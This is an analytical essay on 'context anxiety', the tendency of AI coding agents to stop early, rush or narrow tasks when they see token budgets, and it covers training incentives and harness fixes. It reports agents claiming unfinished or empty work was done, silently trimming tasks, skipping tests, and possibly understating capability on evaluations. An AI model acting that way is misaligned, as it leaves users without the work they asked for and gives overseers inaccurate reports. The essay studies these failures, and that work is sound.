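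The warning also shows that models don't always underestimate the work ahead. Agents' estimates in the forecasting studies were mostly too low, so we would expect a model to accept a budget that can't cover the job. Perhaps even a poor forecaster can see that 20,000 tokens won't cover several hours of coding, but doesn't notice until late in the run that a budget is half what the job needs. Anthropic published no rates for either case.

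Anthropic advises developers to choose a total by running typical tasks without a budget, recording the tokens each one uses, and starting from the 99th percentile, which only one task in a hundred exceeds. Bai and colleagues found that token use varies widely even between runs of the same task, so an average would be a poor choice. If a developer sets the budget at the median, half of all normal runs will need more tokens than the countdown allows.

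The measurement has to include tool results. In the security example, the model generated 15,000 tokens and its tools returned 4,000. A developer who added up only the model's output would budget 15,000 for a job that takes 19,000. The shortfall would be much larger for an agent that reads long files and writes little, as is common in debugging.

### A small test of stated and unstated limits

Few published comparisons of a model's work with and without a stated token budget have a design that readers can check. One that does is a small, unreviewed test on the blog Wondering About AI. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes 250 calls to Sonnet 4.5, which cost about $20. Claude Code helped design the test, wrote its code and scored the answers, and the blog's author checked the results.

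Sonnet 4.5 did five tasks: fixing three bugs, renaming functions across 13 files, answering questions from eight documents, planning and writing a function with tests, and writing three functions from a written specification. It did each task under seven conditions, five or ten times per condition. In the control condition, it had 8,000 tokens for its answer and got no information about limits. A program scored the answers by searching for required items, such as the new function names.

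In the condition closest to a countdown, the prompt included an instruction to be efficient and a statement that about 500 tokens of budget remained for the response, although no such limit was in force. Every answer was correct, as in the control condition. If the runs followed the published plan, there were 50 correct answers out of 50, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. On the planning task, the ratio of plan length to code length was 35% lower than in the control condition.

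In another condition, max_tokens was 250 and the prompt did not mention the limit. The limit cut off 82% of the answers, and the scoring program marked 56% as correct, so at least 38% were both cut off and marked correct. Some of these may have lacked only a closing explanation. In others, the program may have found its keywords in an unfinished answer.

Wondering About AI concludes that telling the model about a limit is better than imposing one silently. This is reasonable, because a model can't plan around a limit it doesn't know about, but the experiment doesn't establish it. One condition told the model about a 500-token limit without enforcing it, while the other silently enforced a limit of 250. A fair comparison would enforce the same limit in both conditions and announce it in only one.

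The article also doesn't report how long the answers were in the stated-budget condition, so a reader can't tell whether the model kept to 500 tokens or ignored the number. Renaming functions in 13 files might well take more than 500. If the model exceeded the budget and finished the job, it didn't stop early, but that isn't evidence that it paced itself well. The shorter plans may be due entirely to the request for efficiency rather than the stated budget.

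The model had no information about the cap, so it wrote answers of the usual length, which the cap truncated. The article describes these answers as silent failures under pressure because they contained no apologetic or hurried language, but a cap the model didn't know about could not have pressured it or given it anything to report.

Another condition gave Sonnet 4.5 about 150,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the task, roughly three quarters of its standard window, and the answers did not get worse. Cognition, however, saw the same model take shortcuts in long sessions. The test apparently involved no tool calls, so Anthropic's service would have stated the total without sending a running count, and a full context may be harmless until a message draws attention to it. The difference may also come from the length of the work, since these were short tasks that needed a single answer, and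 an agent with hours of work ahead has far more reason to ration its tokens.

The model did worse after 15 or 25 earlier exchanges about coding, although the prompt did not mention a budget. All the failures were on one task, writing functions from a specification, where its success rate fell to 10% and then to zero. In some answers it described its test cases in prose instead of writing runnable code. The author attributed this to something like fatigue, but the earlier exchanges were pre-written questions and answers, so the model may just have continued in their style. The author recommends repeating the test with real work instead of the prepared conversation.

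In all of these cases, the model received its budget once, before a short answer, and could plan the whole response around it. An agent with a countdown receives a lower figure after every step and has to decide each time whether to continue.

### When a countdown helps

A countdown corrects a model's estimate of the tokens it has left, $\hat{R}$, but does little to correct its estimate of the tokens it still needs, $\hat{N}$. In tests by Lin and colleagues, $\hat{N}$ was more often too low than too high, even though the models had a count of the tokens they had used. A model with a correct countdown should therefore run over its budget more often than it stops early.

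That makes it hard to explain the reports about Fable 5 by saying the model miscalculated how many tokens it had left. Anthropic advises reassuring the model that it has room left, which would be odd advice if those sessions were really running short. It seems more likely that seeing the count fall can itself prompt a model to wrap up, even when many tokens remain.

A countdown is most likely to help when reaching the limit really does end the work. If software will cut an agent off at 100,000 tokens, a countdown can let the agent write up findings it might otherwise lose. The total also has to be large enough for nearly all runs, and the client must not subtract the same tokens twice. Even then, the benefit is plausible but unproven. Anthropic describes the purpose of task budgets but hasn't published completion rates with and without them.

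A countdown of the context window makes less sense in a harness that compacts the agent's context, because the agent may receive hundreds of messages about an approaching limit that barely affects it. If the developer wants to limit spending, a task budget is better because it covers the whole job and doesn't reset when Anthropic's service compacts the conversation. Otherwise, there is little reason to show the agent a number.

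Developers could test whether a countdown mainly improves pacing or causes false urgency in their own agents by recording how many tasks the agent finishes at different token budgets. Anthropic already suggests starting at the 99th percentile of measured use and then trying higher and lower totals. If the countdown only improves pacing, the agent should finish about as many tasks with ten times the tokens the tasks need as with twice that amount, and fewer only when the budget gets tight. If agents with plenty of tokens to spare finish fewer tasks than agents with no countdown, the countdown is causing false urgency.

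## Explanations from training

A countdown can show a model that few tokens remain, but the habit of wrapping up in response must come at least partly from training. No developer is known to have published an account of which part of training causes it. Cognition could only infer Sonnet 4.5's training from the model's behaviour, and Anthropic said it had trained Claude to do the opposite and use the count to keep working.

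Published training methods show what developers reward, and several could plausibly teach a model to stop early. More than one explanation may be true, and the causes may differ between models. But the explanations make different predictions, so experiments could distinguish between them.

### Runs that software cuts off during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers usually cap the length of an attempt. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that, by default, gives a bad score to responses cut off at the cap. The paper warns that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long, which makes the score a less reliable signal of whether the reasoning was valid.

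An invented scoring rule illustrates how truncation could teach a model to stop early. Suppose a finished task earns 1, an orderly partial result earns $v$, and a run that software cuts off earns 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the limit comes before the end of the work. Carrying on earns $1-p$ on average and stopping earns $v$, so stopping pays when

$$p > 1 - v.$$

If a partial result is worth 0.6, the model should stop once the risk of truncation exceeds 40%. Suppose it has 32,000 tokens left and the work needs a normally distributed number of tokens averaging 30,000. If the standard deviation is 10,000 tokens, the risk is 42% and the model should stop, but if it is 5,000, the risk is 34% and the model should continue. The average and the remaining room are the same in both cases, so the greater uncertainty alone makes stopping the better choice in the first.

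The same rule gives the safety margin that a well-trained model would keep. If the work needs $\mu$ tokens on average with standard deviation $\sigma$, the model should continue only when

$$R > \mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(v),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(v)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the chance of needing more falls to $1-v$. For $v = 0.6$ this is about a quarter of a standard deviation. For $v = 0.9$ it is about 1.3, so with a standard deviation of 10,000 the model would want 42,800 tokens before continuing a job that it expects to take 30,000. If partial work is worth less than half of a finished job, the margin becomes negative, and uncertainty favours carrying on.

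No reasonable margin of this kind would explain why an agent stops with 140,000 tokens left and about 10,000 tokens of work to do. Even with $v = 0.99$ and a standard deviation of 10,000 tokens, it should continue whenever it has more than about 33,300 tokens left. Truncation can explain such a stop only if the agent also estimates $R$ wrongly or has a habit that persists where it no longer helps.

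A model that learned to stop when its context window was nearly full might also do so in a harness that compacts the context, where the risk of truncation stays low however full the window is. If this habit is the cause of early stopping, models trained with compaction should stop early less often than similar models trained with a hard cut-off. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work through compaction, but nobody is known to have published that comparison.

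The rule also assumes that the model chooses only once. A model that knew exactly how many tokens it had left could work until just enough remained for a summary, and submit a partial result only if it hadn't finished by then. A model that can't tell how many tokens remain can't time this, so it has more reason to stop well before the limit. Training with an accurate countdown should therefore teach models to stop later.

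### When partial work earns nothing

If $v$ is zero, the rule never favours stopping, because even a small chance of finishing is worth more than nothing. Coding agents often train with $v$ at zero. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a reward of 1 if its repair passed the tests and 0 otherwise, so a careful note about the remaining work would have earned nothing.

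Pass-or-fail scoring can still reward haste, though, because an unchecked repair has some chance of passing, and that chance takes the place of $v$. During the second pass through the training tasks, Tang's agent ran fewer tests on its own repairs, although it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. Another model that was helping to improve the harness then changed the submission tool to run related tests automatically. The paper doesn't connect the skipped tests with a shortage of tokens, and an agent might drop checks because they rarely change its score. But if pass-or-fail rewards cause false urgency, it should lead to hasty submissions like these rather than openly unfinished work.

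A penalty for running over the limit changes the calculation again. If a cut-off run earns $-c$ instead of 0, stopping pays when

$$p > \frac{1-v}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$, a model that gets nothing for partial work should still quit once truncation is more likely than not.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tried a rule of this kind, which they credit to the developers of the model Kimi K3. They compared eleven ways of training small Qwen3.5 models, mostly on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests in simulated apps by writing code. The agent had a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps, and its input at every turn stated the total budget and how much remained.

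Before this training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training on task success alone improved compliance somewhat, but it remained weak. Ordinary reward training therefore doesn't automatically make a small model cautious about a stated budget.

One of the simplest reward rules gave zero to any run over budget. The share of tasks its agents solved within budget averaged 3.3 percentage points below the best method's. Agents trained with −1 instead of zero generally stayed within budget most often, but their average gap from the best method was 6 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the stronger penalty may have made agents more hesitant near the limit.

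This is probably the most direct published evidence that a reward could produce false urgency, but it is weak. The team didn't check whether the hesitant agents had enough room to finish, and it used one random seed per setting. At larger budgets, the better methods often reached similar success rates, so the caution they produced did little harm once there was room. A model with context anxiety would have kept stopping early even with that room.

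### Penalties for length

Many developers also penalise length before the limit. *DAPO* adds this term to the score of a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[6pt] -1, & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The maximum, $L_{\max}$, was 20,480 tokens, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ was 4,096. A response of up to 16,384 tokens therefore lost nothing, one of 18,432 lost half a point, and one at the maximum lost a full point. The answer scored 1 if it was right and −1 otherwise.

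Under this rule, a model making slow progress does better by guessing. Suppose it has a probability $g$ of being right if it answers now, and $q$ if it reasons on and incurs a penalty of $\pi$. Answering now earns $2g - 1$ on average and continuing earns $2q - 1 - \pi$, so continuing pays only if

$$q - g > \frac{\pi}{2}.$$

Continuing to reason up to 18,432 tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points, and continuing to the maximum must raise it by more than 50.

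Similar penalties were still in use in 2026. *ReSPO* (2026) starts deducting points at 4,096 tokens, half the permitted 8,192. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) gives a response 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 if it contains no final answer in the required format. Even a wrong guess therefore scores one point more than running out of room before answering.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a penalty in a model that the public can use. DeepSeek puts an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100 in the system prompt, and during training deducts an amount that depends on $b$ and on the number of reasoning tokens, $\ell$:

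$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0 \exp\left(-\frac{b - b_{\min}}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length and $C_{\max}$ caps the deduction. Raising $b$ by $\tau$ cuts the deduction per token to about 37% of its previous value. DeepSeek applies this deduction to agent tasks as well as single answers, and its public service offers effort levels of 50, 75 and 100.

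A general length penalty penalizes every reasoning token, so a model could learn to hurry even with an empty context window. If the penalty alone caused early stops, they should depend on the effort setting and hardly at all on the size of the window. In Cognition's workaround, the window size made the difference, so a length penalty can't be the whole explanation for Sonnet 4.5.

Developers of these methods know that penalties can backfire. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns of a "perverse incentive" for its trained controller to end reasoning on questions not yet solved. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that accuracy can collapse abruptly as outputs get shorter, often early in training. In tests for *DARTS* (2026), a heavier length penalty lowered performance on various tasks by 2% to 7%.

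How strongly a penalty encourages giving up depends on the reward for an unsolved problem. In the table, $\alpha$ is a penalty strength between 0 and 1, and for *DAPO*, "far over" means at the maximum length.

| Scoring rule | Right, within budget | Right, far over | Wrong, stopped early | Wrong, far over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 for overspending (Lamb and colleagues) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
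| *HMPO* (2026) | above 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* | 1 | $1-\alpha$ | $-\alpha$ | $-\alpha$ |

A model that won't solve the problem gains a point by stopping early under either of the top two rules. It gains nothing under *HMPO*, which multiplies the correctness score by the brevity score, or under the steering method, which also penalises a wrong answer that leaves much of the budget unused.

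A rule can encourage haste even if it doesn't reward failure. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), part of the score rewards a correct answer in proportion to the budget saved. With a budget of ten units, a correct answer earns 0.8 if the agent uses two units and 0.2 if it uses eight. The agent therefore gains by skipping a check that seldom changes the answer, although it gains nothing by giving up.

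Training a model on several problems under a shared token limit can make it briefer without an explicit length penalty. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), the model works through the problems in order and gets zero for any it doesn't reach. With three problems, a model that uses all its tokens on the first can get at most a third of the full score. Extra reasoning lowers the score only if it leaves too few tokens to answer another problem.

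An earlier paper, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), varied this allowance for a small model that trained on three problems at a time. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, accuracy was 86.6% with the tightest allowance, 87.6% with 5,120 tokens and 88.8% with 6,144. The differences are small, but the tightest allowance also gave the shortest answers. A model trained this way might keep saving tokens for another problem even when there isn't one, though neither paper tests this.

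### Training to hand work over

Some models may wrap up early because developers trained them to. An agent whose job spans several context windows has to write down the state of the work before each window ends, and a developer who scores the whole job will indirectly reward good notes. The model could learn to write these notes whenever it sees a long history or a shrinking count of remaining tokens, and it would then hand off its work even with plenty of room left.

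Cognition took Sonnet 4.5's habit of writing notes as a sign that Anthropic had trained it to keep its working state in files, but thought that reinforcement learning had not yet made the habit reliable. Anthropic has not confirmed this. The model could have learned the habit from public code, where files named CHANGELOG.md are common, but that wouldn't explain why it wrote more notes near the end of its context window.

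The notes are evidence against the idea that the model had simply learned to save tokens, since a length penalty would discourage writing them. Training for handovers would encourage it.

If this explanation is right, early stops should come with summaries or offers of a new session, and hiding the countdown should reduce early stops. Anthropic's guidance for Fable 5 is consistent with both predictions.

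Training can make how an agent works depend on its budget. When Lamb's agents had only 10 steps, they bundled about 1.9 tool calls into each step, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. This was a sensible response, since bundling saves steps. Agents trained on task success alone made about one call per step at any budget. These results make it plausible that, as Cognition suggests, training taught Sonnet 4.5 to make fewer parallel calls as its context window filled, since each call adds tokens.

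Training software sometimes forces a model to wrap up. For one kind of number puzzle, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) allows 512 tokens per sub-problem. Fifty tokens before that limit, the software ends the reasoning and starts the answer, because the model had sometimes carried unfinished work into the next turn. If training treats that forced ending as the model's own text, the model could learn to stop reasoning at about 462 tokens whether or not it has finished.

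Reminders could have a similar effect. The harness that Tang and colleagues used in training included messages that reminded the agent to reserve steps for checking and submission. When they removed all the added tools and messages after training, the share of faults that the agent repaired fell by as much as 7.7 percentage points. The agent had come to rely on the harness, but they did not measure the effect of the reminders separately. A habit learned from reminders could also persist after they are removed.

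### Phrases copied from text

A language model might stop early or rush without estimating how many tokens it has left. People often shorten long lists with "for brevity" or "the rest follows the same pattern", and older chat models, which had smaller output limits, wrote that they were stopping "due to length limits". A language model first learns by predicting large amounts of text, much of it from the web. After 200 nearly identical lines, such a phrase may be a likely continuation however much room is left.

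Developers already remove some text of this kind for other reasons. DeepSeek removed the outputs of less capable models from the training data for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* because those outputs added little information. Training two otherwise identical models, one with these phrases in its data and one without, would directly test the phrases' effect.

If imitation is the cause, models should remark on length in long, repetitive answers even when the window is nearly empty, and stating a generous limit should do little to prevent this. The Tower of Hanoi results fit the first prediction, since the remarks generally became more common as the list of moves grew. Cognition's workaround doesn't fit the imitation explanation, because a stock phrase about length shouldn't depend on the size of the window.

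Imitation should also be possible to reverse with different examples. *Lost in Context* reports an experiment that comes close to testing this.

### Fine-tuning on solutions without worried remarks

The team at MIT fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, by training it further on Tower of Hanoi solutions from GPT-OSS-20B itself and several commercial models. The team kept only correct solutions in which a judge model found no expressed concern about output length. It trained GPT-OSS-20B to reproduce the reasoning but not the final list of moves, so that the training would change how the model approached a puzzle without teaching it particular answers.

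In the main test, the examples had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. The rate of detected worry fell from 0.05 to 0.02 at three disks, from 0.28 to 0.12 at five, and from 0.63 to 0.34 at seven. The paper describes the overall reduction as more than 50%, but at seven disks it was 46%.

The team also trained a control model on correct solutions without removing the worried ones, using the same amount of data and the same settings. The table shows the share of puzzles each version solved.

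| Puzzle | Before fine-tuning | Worried solutions removed | All correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7×7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 9×9 grid | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 puzzles of each kind. If so, the gain at five disks is from 23 puzzles to 25 and the gain at seven is one puzzle, so neither shows that the model got better at the Tower of Hanoi.

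The gain on the 5×5 grids is larger, from one puzzle to nine, and the model had seen no grids in its fine-tuning data. But the control model, which was trained without the filter for worry, solved seven, a gain of 20.0 points compared with 26.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on correct solutions in general. The filter can account for at most two more puzzles, which could easily be chance.

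The filter seems to matter more at five disks, where the model trained without worried solutions solved 25 puzzles and the control solved 14. That gap is too large to dismiss as luck with the test puzzles, but its cause is less clear. Removing the worried solutions may also have changed the mix of easy and hard puzzles in the data, the length of the reasoning, or the share of solutions from each commercial model. Any of these might explain why the control did worse.

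The paper doesn't report how often the worried remarks appeared in the control, so it is unclear whether the filter reduced them or whether any training on correct solutions would have done so. The result is also uncertain because the final rate at five disks is lower than the rate at which the judges wrongly flagged harmless reasoning in the earlier check.

A model can also learn to leave out a phrase without changing what it does. Fine-tuning may have changed more than GPT-OSS-20B's wording, because the model afterward wrote as many as 38,000 tokens on puzzles that it still got wrong. But a seven-disk answer takes only about 1,650 tokens, at the paper's 13 tokens per move, so the extra persistence was not necessarily useful.

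The experiment makes it likely that training can change how often a model writes that an answer is too long. That supports imitation in a broad sense, but it doesn't show how the habit began. The experiment also didn't include any of the agents in the field reports, or a long session in which the context fills up.

### A limit learned in training

Models often train under tighter token limits than they have in use. For one set of problems, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* trains a small Qwen3 model with a limit of 8,000 tokens and tests it with 16,000. DeepSeek began the initial text training of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* with sequences of 64,000 tokens and extended them to a million only after 34 trillion of the 45 trillion training tokens.

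A token cap during training can affect a model that is never told about it. If software cuts off every attempt that reaches 8,000 tokens, all the rewarded attempts are shorter than that, and training makes the model more likely to stop before 8,000 tokens.

If the model learned a limit from the cap used in training, its stops should cluster around a fixed length whatever the size of the deployed window, and that length should change if the developer repeats the training with a larger cap. DeepSeek reports that raising the maximum context to a million tokens during reinforcement learning continued to improve results on very long tasks. That fits a learned limit, but the longer runs could also have taught the model skills that long tasks require.

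A stated budget can apparently override what a model experienced in training. Lamb's step budgets went up to 29 in training. On harder tasks, the larger model's success kept rising when the researchers stated budgets above 29. The model saw its remaining budget at every turn, so the result may not hold for a model that has to guess its limit.

A learned limit might explain why Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its remaining tokens were so exact and so consistently low. If it had learned to treat 180,000 tokens (an invented figure) as the end of a 200,000-token window, it would estimate that 80,000 remained after using 100,000, and that 30,000 remained after using 150,000. Both estimates would be precise but 20,000 too low. Cognition could test this by checking in its logs whether the error stayed the same as the window filled.

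Cognition's workaround rules out one version of this explanation. If the model had learned to stop after a fixed number of tokens, a larger window would not have helped.

### The budget as an excuse

A model may also stop for another reason and then cite its budget because that is a plausible explanation. It might have lost track of the plan, reached a difficult step, or learned to end its turn after a certain amount of work. In that case, a larger budget would change the reason it gives but not how often it stops.

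Agents also stop early for reasons other than budgets. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts, with a limit of 5 million tokens per run. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent used up its budget and the harness stopped it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, often marked its task complete early in the run, and the paper attributes many of the weak results to failures unrelated to tracking the budget. It doesn't report that the model blamed a shortage of tokens, so this is evidence that the model stopped early, but not that it used the budget as an excuse.

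The agent in O'Reilly's account justified putting off work by citing a release that nobody had planned. A model can also learn to call every task impossible, as a small Qwen model did when Lin and colleagues trained it with rewards alone. Because the verdict is the same for every task, it gives no information about the task or the budget.

Reasoning traces can't settle the matter, because they don't reliably show what caused a model's behaviour. They can contain a false reason, as in the tests by Turpin and colleagues, or omit the real one, as in Anthropic's experiments with the "desperate" vector.

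*Lost in Context* cites Turpin's work and acknowledges that a detector based on explicit remarks may miss models that disengage silently. It says less about the opposite risk, that a remark about length may be unrelated to the failure. It divides failures into anxiety-driven and capability-driven ones, which works only if the remarks reflect the cause at least roughly.

Cognition's workaround is the best evidence that concern about the budget sometimes does cause a model to stop early or rush, because a larger window doesn't make the model more skilled or the task easier. Other models, or models on shorter tasks, may still cite the budget as an excuse. An experimenter could test for this by running the same tasks with several stated budgets, all large enough to finish the work, and recording separately how often the agent stops early and what reason it gives.

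## What the behaviour costs an agent and what reduces it

The user gets the same unfinished work whether the budget caused the model to stop early or was only an excuse, but the cause matters when a developer chooses a remedy.

### Damage to reliability

Stopping early does more harm when the result looks complete. If an agent writes one test file out of five and mentions the other four, the user at least knows what is missing.

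Skipped tests are a likely result of false urgency, although their link to token budgets is an inference. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote and ran short tests more readily than earlier models, which generally made long tasks more reliable. It didn't say whether the model skipped tests when it took shortcuts. Tests would be an obvious thing to cut because they use tokens, often come last, and leave no visible gap when skipped.

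Anthropic provides more direct evidence that agents narrow the job. It lists Fable 5 trimming its own work as one sign of concern about its context budget. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic supplies an instruction not to narrow a task without saying so and to let the user decide on any reduction. This is weaker evidence because the instruction also forbids widening the task and doesn't mention budgets.

Agents often report partial work as finished, but token budgets may have little to do with most of these cases. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) logged every notable failure of a coding agent. In 11 of 22 incidents in one week and 16 of 34 in the next, the agent claimed that something worked, but the user found that it didn't. The log covers several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 with a million-token window, and Meiklejohn doesn't attribute the false claims to a shortage of tokens.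 A developer who finds such claims in long sessions could therefore check how often they occur in short ones.

Notes that an agent writes to prepare for a shortage of tokens also use up tokens. The summaries Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Cognition's sessions count toward the same context window as its work, so 20,000 tokens of unnecessary notes leave 20,000 fewer for the task.

False urgency should also make evaluation scores understate what a model can do, though this too is an inference. The 15.3-point accuracy gap in *Lost in Context* doesn't measure the effect, because it may have other causes. As an invented example, suppose a model would solve 90% of short tasks and 60% of long ones if it always kept working. If it needlessly abandons 2% of the short tasks and 25% of the long ones, and those tasks are no harder than the rest, it will score about 88% and 45%. An evaluator could easily mistake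 the 15 points lost on long tasks for a lack of skill. The mistake is most serious when a low score reassures people, as in a test for dangerous capabilities.

### Running out in the middle of a task

An agent that ignores its context limit can do just as much harm. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes Claude agents building a web application over many sessions, each of which began with no memory of the last. Given only a broad request, such as to copy Anthropic's chat site, an agent tended to attempt everything at once and often ran out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next session found half-built, undocumented code, had to guess what had happened, and spent substantial time getting the basic application to work again.

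Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summaries did not always pass on clear instructions. The post says Opus 4.5 would fall short in this way. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.5 had largely lost its context anxiety, so a model that no longer wraps up early may still plan badly around its context limit.

Anthropic responded by making the steps smaller. The first session set up a start-up script, a progress log and an initial commit (a saved version of the code). Each later session made incremental progress and had to leave the code orderly enough for someone else to build on. An agent that ran out of room would then lose at most part of one feature. This also limits the damage when an agent stops early, since the next session still starts from working code.

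An agent that saves its work only when it is finished loses more when it is interrupted. *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, by pushtoprod, describes a coding agent that reached its turn limit while implementing a feature. Its prompt told it not to commit code until the tests passed. This rule keeps half-finished work out of the project, but it can leave an interrupted run with nothing committed. The developer resumed the task and the agent reported success, but a code review found an empty branch.

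A remedy for false urgency therefore shouldn't simply teach the agent to ignore limits.

### From context resets to "dead weight"

Anthropic's engineers dealt with both problems while developing a harness for long coding jobs. In a later post on building whole applications, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 had such strong context anxiety that compaction alone was not enough for good work on long tasks, so context resets became essential to the harness.

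With Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the resets. Its agents worked in one continuous session for the whole build, and automatic compaction kept the history short. Anthropic wrote in that post that Opus 4.5 had "largely removed" the behaviour. *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Neither account reports how often either model showed the behaviour.

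Opus 4.5 succeeded with compaction and other changes in the new harness. One agent expanded the user's request into a full specification, another built one feature at a time, and a third tested the result. When Opus 4.6 arrived, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into single features, and the building agent still worked coherently for more than two hours.

When Anthropic's engineer first tried to simplify the harness, he or she cut it back radically, couldn't reproduce the earlier results, and couldn't tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better. The same method suits any fix for false urgency, since a fix that one model needs may only add overhead for the next. But Anthropic reported context-budget concern again in Fable 5, so it makes sense for developers to keep removed fixes easy to restore.

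### Why a summary can keep the urgency alive

Anthropic says context anxiety can persist after compaction because the agent doesn't get a clean slate. Its post gives no mechanism, but the summary is a plausible cause. It might record that the agent was running short of room, or that it had decided to leave four test files for later. Even a note in the heading that an earlier conversation grew too long could act as a cue. All of this would stay in the model's input after compaction had freed most of the window.

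Sonnet 4.5 also received a count of its token usage, which should have dropped after each compaction. If the model still wrapped up early, the text left in its context is a more likely reason than a wrong estimate of how much room remained.

A reset removes those words unless the outgoing agent repeats them in its handover. Some forms of compaction come close to a reset. Anthropic recommends that developers whose own software compacts a Fable 5.1 session replace the whole history with one summary and the new user message. The summary's contents then probably matter more than whether the developer calls the procedure compaction or a reset.

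Anthropic instructs the model to keep problems and their solutions, rejected approaches, decisions and constraints, the current state, open items, and details that would be hard to reconstruct in that summary. The model could therefore include a choice to postpone work for lack of space as a decision. A developer could add instructions to omit remarks about remaining space and list postponed work as still to be done. The developer could test this by resuming the same session from two summaries that differ only in whether they include those remarks.

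### What a reset costs

According to Anthropic, resets make the harness more complex, use extra tokens and slow every run. The outgoing agent has to write a handover, and the new agent has to work out what has been done before it can continue. In its general prompting guide, Anthropic suggests telling the new agent to read the progress notes, test records and version history, and then run a basic test of the whole application.

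As a hypothetical example, suppose each handover takes 3,000 tokens to write and each new agent uses 20,000 tokens to get started. Three resets then use 69,000 tokens, which adds about 12% to a job that needs 600,000 tokens of work. That overhead is reasonable if the agents would otherwise abandon a quarter of such jobs, but for a model that doesn't stop early, the resets mostly add delay.

Lost detail is harder to measure. Cognition found gaps in Sonnet 4.5's own notes, and Anthropic points out that it is hard to know which tokens later turns will need. Compaction also risks losing detail. Anthropic's hosted agent service reduces this risk by storing the full record of a session outside the context window, where an agent can reread selected parts. The agent can then recover what a poor summary left out, provided it notices that something is missing.

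Despite these drawbacks, Anthropic's general guide advises developers to consider starting a fresh context window instead of using compaction, because its latest models are good at working out a project's state from its files. The advice suits coding better than a long negotiation with a customer, where most of the state is in the conversation.

### Telling the model what happens at the limit

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes less work than resetting the context. In October 2025, Anthropic offered a passage for Sonnet 4.5 with instructions not to stop early over token budgets, because the harness would compact the context automatically, and to save progress as the limit approached. A year later, Anthropic's guide for all current models contained the same passage almost word for word.

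The passage addresses both failures by instructing the agent to continue and to save its work. It is safe only if the harness compacts the context. If the harness instead stops at the end of the window, an agent that follows the instruction never to stop early will run into the limit. For long tasks, the guide adds a prompt that encourages the model to use all of its context but warns against running out with significant uncommitted work.

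The reminder's position in the prompt may matter less for newer models than it did for Sonnet 4.5, which Cognition had to remind at both the beginning and end. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that earlier models sometimes needed repeated instructions. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models, such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding tests, but it didn't test instructions about budgets separately. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* still recommends a second reminder near the end of a long prompt when the developer wants concise replies.

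Anthropic suggests reassuring Fable 5 that it has ample context left. That statement becomes false as the window fills, so the harness should remove it while it is still true.

In its guidance for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that much of the longer prompt's effect comes from the opening sentence, which tells the model that it is working autonomously. The prompt then states that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. If this information prevents most of the unfinished turns, the model was probably ending its turns early to let the user reply, and not mainly out of concern about tokens. Anthropic warns that the prompt can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

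Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 has no remedy for early stopping. In it, Anthropic claims, without giving figures, that the model completes full tasks without leaving placeholders and works consistently throughout its million-token window. OpenAI advises developers who use GPT-5.5 for long tasks to define success criteria and rules for stopping. Such rules give the agent a reason to stop that doesn't depend on how much room it assumes it has.

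A generous budget prevents real shortages but lets a failing agent use more tokens before anything stops it. If the harness compacts the context, explaining compaction to the agent is a better default than showing it a countdown. If the software cuts the agent off instead, a countdown is more useful, and the developer should also have the agent save working versions often.

### Checks that don't depend on the agent's word

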